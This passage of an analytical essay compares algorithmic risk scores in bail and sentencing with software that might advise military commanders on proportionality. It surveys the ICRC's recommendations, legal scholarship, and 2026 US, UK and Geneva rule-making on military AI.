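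Imai and colleagues also criticize risk scores for predicting only what will happen if the judge does nothing. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court without bail. They get the same score, even if cash bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's unchanged. The researchers propose "triage scores" that account for the risk with and without bail, the cost of bail, and the regret of detaining someone unnecessarily.

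Using this approach, they found that whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depended on how they weighed the harms involved. The more harmful they considered cash bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked. The trial could measure how judges responded to the PSA, but someone still had to decide how much unnecessary bail matters.

### Consistency or a policy choice in disguise

Unaided judges can be inconsistent. The research review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A simulated algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other judges seem to have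 made better use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating details.

Supporters can therefore argue that recommendations protect defendants from arbitrary detention. In Kentucky, elected legislators set a lenient cut-off in a public law, which is arguably better than letting each judge apply a private cut-off.

Critics worry that a recommendation makes a political choice look scientific. Pilar Weiss of the Community Justice Exchange, an advocacy group, told The Intercept (2020) that risk assessment had become "a totally political, manipulated, secret process" in many places. Changing the recommendations can also make decisions harsher. Albright cites a study of American immigration detention in which releases fell by half after officials removed recommendations to release people, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

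Both sides have a point, because the same cut-off can make judges more consistent and also carry out a policy. The recommendation misleads a judge who hears "recommended for detention" and believes the data require detention. Publishing the cut-off and naming the officials who chose it would reduce that problem, but judges would still face pressure to comply.

That pressure is often weak. *Man and machine* concludes that risk assessments have had at most modest effects and that judges often override them. In Virginia, the assessments' influence on sentencing fell over time. The American Constitution Society (2018) similarly reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Kentucky's recommendation changed many bail decisions, but such changes don't necessarily keep many more people out of jail.

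### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to let judges use risk scores without letting the scores determine the sentence. Eric Loomis objected that his sentencing judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose method neither he nor the judge could examine. The court ruled that this did not violate his right to due process, because the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

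The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the limits the court set. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must explain which other factors support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn them of the score's limitations.

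These rules require judges to state their reasons, but they can't ensure that the reasons came before the decision. A judge who sees a high score may look for facts that support a harsh sentence, and the written explanation would look the same as one from a judge who ignored the score. Comparing decisions made with and without the score, as the bail trials did, is a better test of its influence.

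### What carries over to military commanders

Kentucky's experience suggests that adding "strike recommended" to a casualty estimate could change decisions even if the estimate stays the same. The direction of the recommendation matters as much as its accuracy, because an officer who follows it could shift some of the blame to the system. An officer whose superiors demand more targets might find it easier to approve a doubtful strike, and a recommendation to hold fire could protect an officer who let a target escape.

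The mistakes commanders fear depend on which ones other people will notice. A judge's visible mistake is releasing the wrong person, which creates pressure to detain, and Kentucky's recommendation worked against that pressure. A commander may be blamed for soldiers who die because a strike did not happen, while civilian deaths from a strike may go uncounted. A recommendation to strike would then add to the pressure the commander already faces.

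Judges and officers differ less in time pressure than one might expect. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes, and Utah's worked from files without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Unlike a strike, though, a bail decision can be changed at a later hearing. Judges are also more independent than officers, who might treat a recommendation from headquarters as an order. So the modest effects on judges don't show that the effects on officers would also be modest.

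Courts get much better feedback than armies do. The PSA's designers had about 750,000 past cases to learn from, and court records show who missed a hearing. Armies often lack comparable records of the civilians they have killed.

An army could still measure the effect of adding a recommendation. If its officers already see casualty estimates in exercises, it could introduce a recommendation only for strikes below a chosen number of expected deaths. It could then compare decisions just above and just below that number, before and after the change, as Albright did in Kentucky. If approvals rose only where the recommendation appeared, the army would know that officers were responding to the recommendation as well as the estimate.

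## The Red Cross position and the rules governments are considering

No treaty specifies which judgments an army's software may offer a commander, whereas Kentucky's legislators decided in a public law which defendants judges should release without money bail. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that states have charged with protecting people in war, proposed limits in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*.

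The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that computer outputs "can inform but must not displace" these determinations. In its view, the law binds the people who use a system rather than the system itself.

The ICRC's position allows software to do more than supply facts. It defines decision-support systems as tools that present "analyses, recommendations and predictions", so it expects some of them to propose actions. It notes without objection that some armed forces use computers to estimate civilian casualties and commanders treat the result as one source of information. It also sees uses for AI in choosing weapons that reduce harm, tracking where civilians are and recognizing protective emblems.

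The paper doesn't mention software that declares a strike proportionate, but its test is what a person does with the output. An officer who reads "not excessive", studies the ammunition depot and reaches the same conclusion has still made the determination, while one who attacks solely because of the output is, in the ICRC's words, a "human rubber stamp". By that test, an estimate of expected deaths can also displace judgment if officers approve every strike below a certain number.

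### What the recommendations would require of a verdict

The submission ends with 16 preliminary, non-binding recommendations for armed forces and developers. Several would apply to a system that labelled an attack "proportionate".

| Recommendation | What it would mean for such a system |
|---|---|
| Interfaces should let users understand and challenge the output | An officer could see how the system reached its verdict and dispute it |
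| Developers should test the system in realistic conditions, including how users respond | Testers would check whether officers accept bad verdicts |
| Developers should retest after any change that alters the system's function or effects | Lowering the weight of a civilian death from 3 points to 1 would require new tests |
| States must review the legality of systems that form part of how they use a weapon | Lawyers would examine the system and the likelihood of automation bias |
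| Armed forces should first ask whether to use AI for the task at all | Some uses might be ruled out entirely |
| Users must never rely on the output as their only source for a legal assessment | The officer would need other information about the target |

The recommendation on interfaces asks developers to show the weighting and age of the underlying datasets, but it doesn't specifically ask them to show how much a civilian death counts against military advantage. A screen could show that the system relied mostly on last week's drone video without showing whether it had applied Commander A's weight or Commander B's.

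The ICRC wants especially strict standards of reliability for decisions on the use of force. Casualty estimates can meet such standards, but verdicts on proportionality are hard to test because, as the 2020 experiment showed, there are no agreed correct answers to compare them with. Tests could still establish that the system is consistent and that officers notice its obvious mistakes.

The recommendation on restricted uses is therefore the most serious obstacle to machine verdicts. Under it, armed forces should make sure that a system has "clear, well-defined goals" and good data before they use it. Estimating how many people are in a building at 3 a.m. is a clear goal, but deciding whether the harm is excessive is not, because states have never defined "excessive". A ministry could make the goal clear by setting its own limit, but the software would then only flag strikes that exceed it.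 The ICRC does not draw this conclusion itself, though it does rule out using AI for nuclear command and control and for producing target profiles or recommendations that go straight to weapons that attack people autonomously.

Two other recommendations address how officers work. The first is that armed forces consider slowing down at certain points to give people time to think, which would rule out twenty-second reviews. The second is that they examine after an operation how users responded to the system, and suspend it if problems appear.

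### The argument from accountability

Why must a person make the determination, if a machine might make it as well? The ICRC's answer rests largely on accountability. Spelled out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people.
2. One of these duties is to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.
3. Someone who makes a judgment has reasons for it and can defend them.
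4. Nobody can punish a machine or make it answer to the victims' families.
5. If a commander merely adopts a machine's verdict, then no person has made the judgment the law requires, and no person can answer for the reasons behind it.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* supports the first step by pointing out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law depends on what human beings decide and do. It concludes that machine processes cannot take over decisions about what is lawful. Jensen would reject the first step because he thinks Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who must perform it.

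The third step matters more. Suppose an investigator asks why four deaths were not excessive for the depot. The commander might reply that the depot supplied guns that were shelling a town. The investigator can check whether that was true and argue about whether it was enough. If the commander only cites the software's assessment, the investigator learns why the commander felt confident but not why the depot was worth four lives.

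The same objection is much weaker against estimates. "The software counted twelve residents, and its counts are usually within two" is a good reason to believe that about twelve people live in a building. People often rely on instruments they don't understand, provided someone has checked them. The objection is therefore a reason to treat estimates and verdicts differently, but the ICRC's recommendations mostly treat them alike.

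The requirement doesn't forbid a commander to read the software's verdict on proportionality. A commander who consults the software and can then defend the decision in their own words has met the requirement, even if their reasons are terrible. Accountability may deter some bad judgments by ensuring that someone can be blamed for them, but it doesn't ensure that a commander's judgment is good.

### Woodcock on how software changes legal reasoning

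The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock argues that decision support can change legal reasoning even when a person makes the final decision. Woodcock treats proportionality as a standard rather than a rule. A speed limit is a rule, and a camera can apply it. A standard such as "excessive" requires discretion, and lawyers, commanders and their staff give it meaning by applying it case by case.

Woodcock concludes that systems that predict whether a strike is proportionate are unfit for that purpose, even as advisers, for three reasons. They compare the strike with patterns in their training data, but the law requires a judgment about the particular strike in its own circumstances. They need numbers, but civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. And they cannot value human life, because they have no experience of living or of facing death.

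Woodcock made the point about circumstances soon after the release of ChatGPT, and it is weaker now. A current language model can read a description of a particular depot and discuss facts that no designer listed in advance. Officers also learn from past cases. The point about valuing life is harder to assess. Officers' descriptions of the first weeks in Gaza suggest that a commander who understands what death means may still give civilians little weight.

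The "reasonable military commander" standard comes from the shared experience of people who have had to make these decisions. Woodcock's most original point is that if officers learn what is reasonable by watching what software approves, and developers train the next version on those officers' decisions, the standard for judging the software will increasingly come from the software itself. A commander's signature on every order would not prevent this, but armies could partly prevent it by having officers judge practice cases without the system and using those judgments to review it.

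Woodcock sees milder risks in systems that provide only information. They can mislead officers when a war differs from the training data, and officers may be unable to see why. In one experiment, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle. Officers who receive a confident label may also stop looking for facts the system can't represent. These risks are reasons to test such systems carefully, but they don't show that officers would reason better with less information.

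### Lawyers' advice and software's advice

Commanders already take advice on proportionality from military lawyers. Since a lawyer is allowed to tell a commander "I don't think four deaths would be excessive," a defender of machine verdicts can ask why software shouldn't be allowed to provide the same advice.

One difference is that a commander can question the lawyer, and an investigator can do so later. The lawyer can also lose a career over dishonest advice. A language model can give reasons when asked, but they may not be the ones that determined its answer. Judging by the experiments of Krügel and colleagues, reasons might not make officers more critical. The same applies to reasons from human advisers, and some commanders probably ask no further questions once a lawyer approves.

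Scale is a more important difference, because a lawyer with a strange view of proportionality affects only some strikes, while one model could advise on all of them.

A second reply is that a ministry could declare the commander responsible for every strike, whatever the software recommended. This works for discipline within an army, but a conviction under the Rome Statute depends on what the commander knew. If the software had labeled the strike proportionate, he could plead that he honestly believed it was. The plea might fail if the harm was obviously extreme, but an estimate of forty civilian deaths would not have given him that defense.

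The strongest objection to the ICRC's position is that better advice might save civilians. Suppose that commanders acting alone approve 10 strikes in every 100 that nearly all experts would call excessive, and that with a machine's verdict they approve only 4. Requiring unaided judgment would then lead to six more such strikes and the deaths they cause. The ICRC says its approach to weapons is always "effects-based", so it can't dismiss those deaths as irrelevant. Woodcock objects that the law regulates how commanders reason as well as what results. That may be correct as an account of the law, but the people being bombed have little reason to accept a worse result because the commander reasoned properly.

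Nobody knows whether software would have this effect. The example also depends on cases where experts agree. Where they disagree, a change in approvals can't be shown to have corrected any mistakes. A system might also prevent the six strikes without giving a verdict, for example by warning that a school's records are out of date or that a smaller bomb would be enough.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

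Governments have focused on weapons that attack without further human intervention. Only some of their rules and proposals also cover software that advises a person, and none of those discussed below appears to distinguish between software that gives an estimate and software that gives a verdict on proportionality.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover decision support? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
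| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | It governs weapon systems, so separate advisory software appears to fall outside it | Human judgment over the use of force |
| Senate defense bill (2026) | Its provision on human oversight has the same focus on weapons | Would write the directive into law |
| Gillibrand bill (2026) | Yes, as "lethal targeting support" | A designated person who can override the system |
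| Slotkin bill (2026) | Its limit on killing concerns autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgment |
| British policy | Its best-known commitment concerns weapons | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| UN resolution 79/239 (2024) | Yes, as part of military AI in general | Asked for views and imposed no detailed rules |
| Draft elements for a Geneva agreement | No, unless the system forms part of an autonomous weapon | Human judgment and control |

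U.S. Senator Mark Kelly added the provision that would turn the directive into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Senate committee's text would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository could record that software had counted 12 people in a building that held 30. It would be less useful for judgments of proportionality, because a system that wrongly judges a strike proportionate may have worked as its designers intended. The committee's text would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not its use in nuclear targeting.

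Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closer to the Red Cross position. Its main principle is that AI may support but not replace human judgment in "high-consequence decisions", according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). These include decisions that involve lethal targeting support, and each needs a designated person with documented authority and a practical ability to override or stop the system. Both "4 expected deaths" and "not excessive" would seem to count as such support. The bill would therefore identify who answers for the depot strike, but that person could have the power to override the verdict without having their own reasons for accepting it.

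The Democrats' bill would also require a senior Pentagon official to approve high-consequence uses of AI, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to say the bill would "prohibit" military uses of AI, and worried about what a senior official who favors the technology might approve. A single approval of a targeting system could lead to thousands of strikes.

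Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgment. Its supporters do not oppose military AI, and *AI Guardrails Act* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026) calls on the department to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reviewed the Senate proposals in July and found that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

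Britain's 2022 commitment to human involvement likewise concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In its 2025 defense review, Britain promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and advisory software would operate within that web. Britain has also told the diplomats in Geneva that states need to clarify how autonomy affects proportionality assessments. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles would require users to consider whether civilians are present and how well the weapon performs, but they leave open how to weigh these facts.

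The UN resolution has the broadest scope but requires the least. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the secretary-general to collect views. The ICRC's submission was one of the replies.

### The November 2026 agreement in Geneva

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention's members decide by consensus, and the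 United States and Russia were among those opposed. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the set of draft elements from which the CCW GGE on LAWS starts, defines the weapons as those that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. Setting the target's parameters beforehand does not count as intervention, so the definition covers a missile that searches for tanks by itself even though a person described the tanks. It does not cover Lavender if an officer approved each name. The definition doesn't specify how much attention the officer must pay, so twenty seconds might be enough to take a system outside it.

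An instrument on these terms would still affect programs like Arkin's governor, which calculates proportionality after a person has activated the weapon. The ICRC argues that commanders must assess every possible strike before they activate such a weapon. Suppose a drone might find a missile launcher in any of ten places. In nine of them it would kill no civilians, and in the tenth, beside a market, it would kill 20. On the ICRC's view, the commander has to exclude the market unless 20 deaths would be acceptable there, even if the average of two deaths across the ten places would be acceptable. The governor might provide an extra check during the flight, but it could not replace the commander's assessment.

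The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends keeping the draft elements' existing requirements for human judgment and control, realistic testing and adequate predictability. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These limits would make difficult proportionality questions arise less often in the use of autonomous weapons, without anyone having to decide how a machine should answer them.

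The experts adopted the elements by consensus despite disagreement about what they mean. According to a UN transcript, Turkey put on record at the adoption that the references to human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law. That reading changes little if existing law already requires a person to judge proportionality, as the ICRC believes, but the references may require much less if Jensen is right about existing law.

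### States, companies and "lawful by design"

Because few rules cover decision support, much depends on what companies build and what armies ask them for. Officials and companies increasingly speak of making military AI "lawful by design". In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) agree that developers should think about the law early, but warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to ensure compliance. They call for realistic expectations of what design can achieve and for clear legal responsibilities.

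For estimates, the company can build the system and report its error rates, and the army can test it on its own data. A verdict also requires a judgment about how much civilian deaths should count, which a company has no authority to make. If engineers set the weight of a civilian death at 1 point because the software required a number, and the ministry never asked about it, the company has chosen the standard by which the army decides whom it may kill. The state would still be responsible for the strikes, but its officials could not explain the weight.

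Companies can refuse to provide proportionality verdicts, much as Anthropic refused to lift two other limits on Claude. That protects civilians only as long as the company keeps refusing and no competitor provides them. Companies also have their own reason for caution. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a technology company's facilities are normally civilian but can become lawful targets if they contribute effectively to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. An enemy planning such an attack would have to judge whether the expected deaths of the company's civilian staff were excessive.
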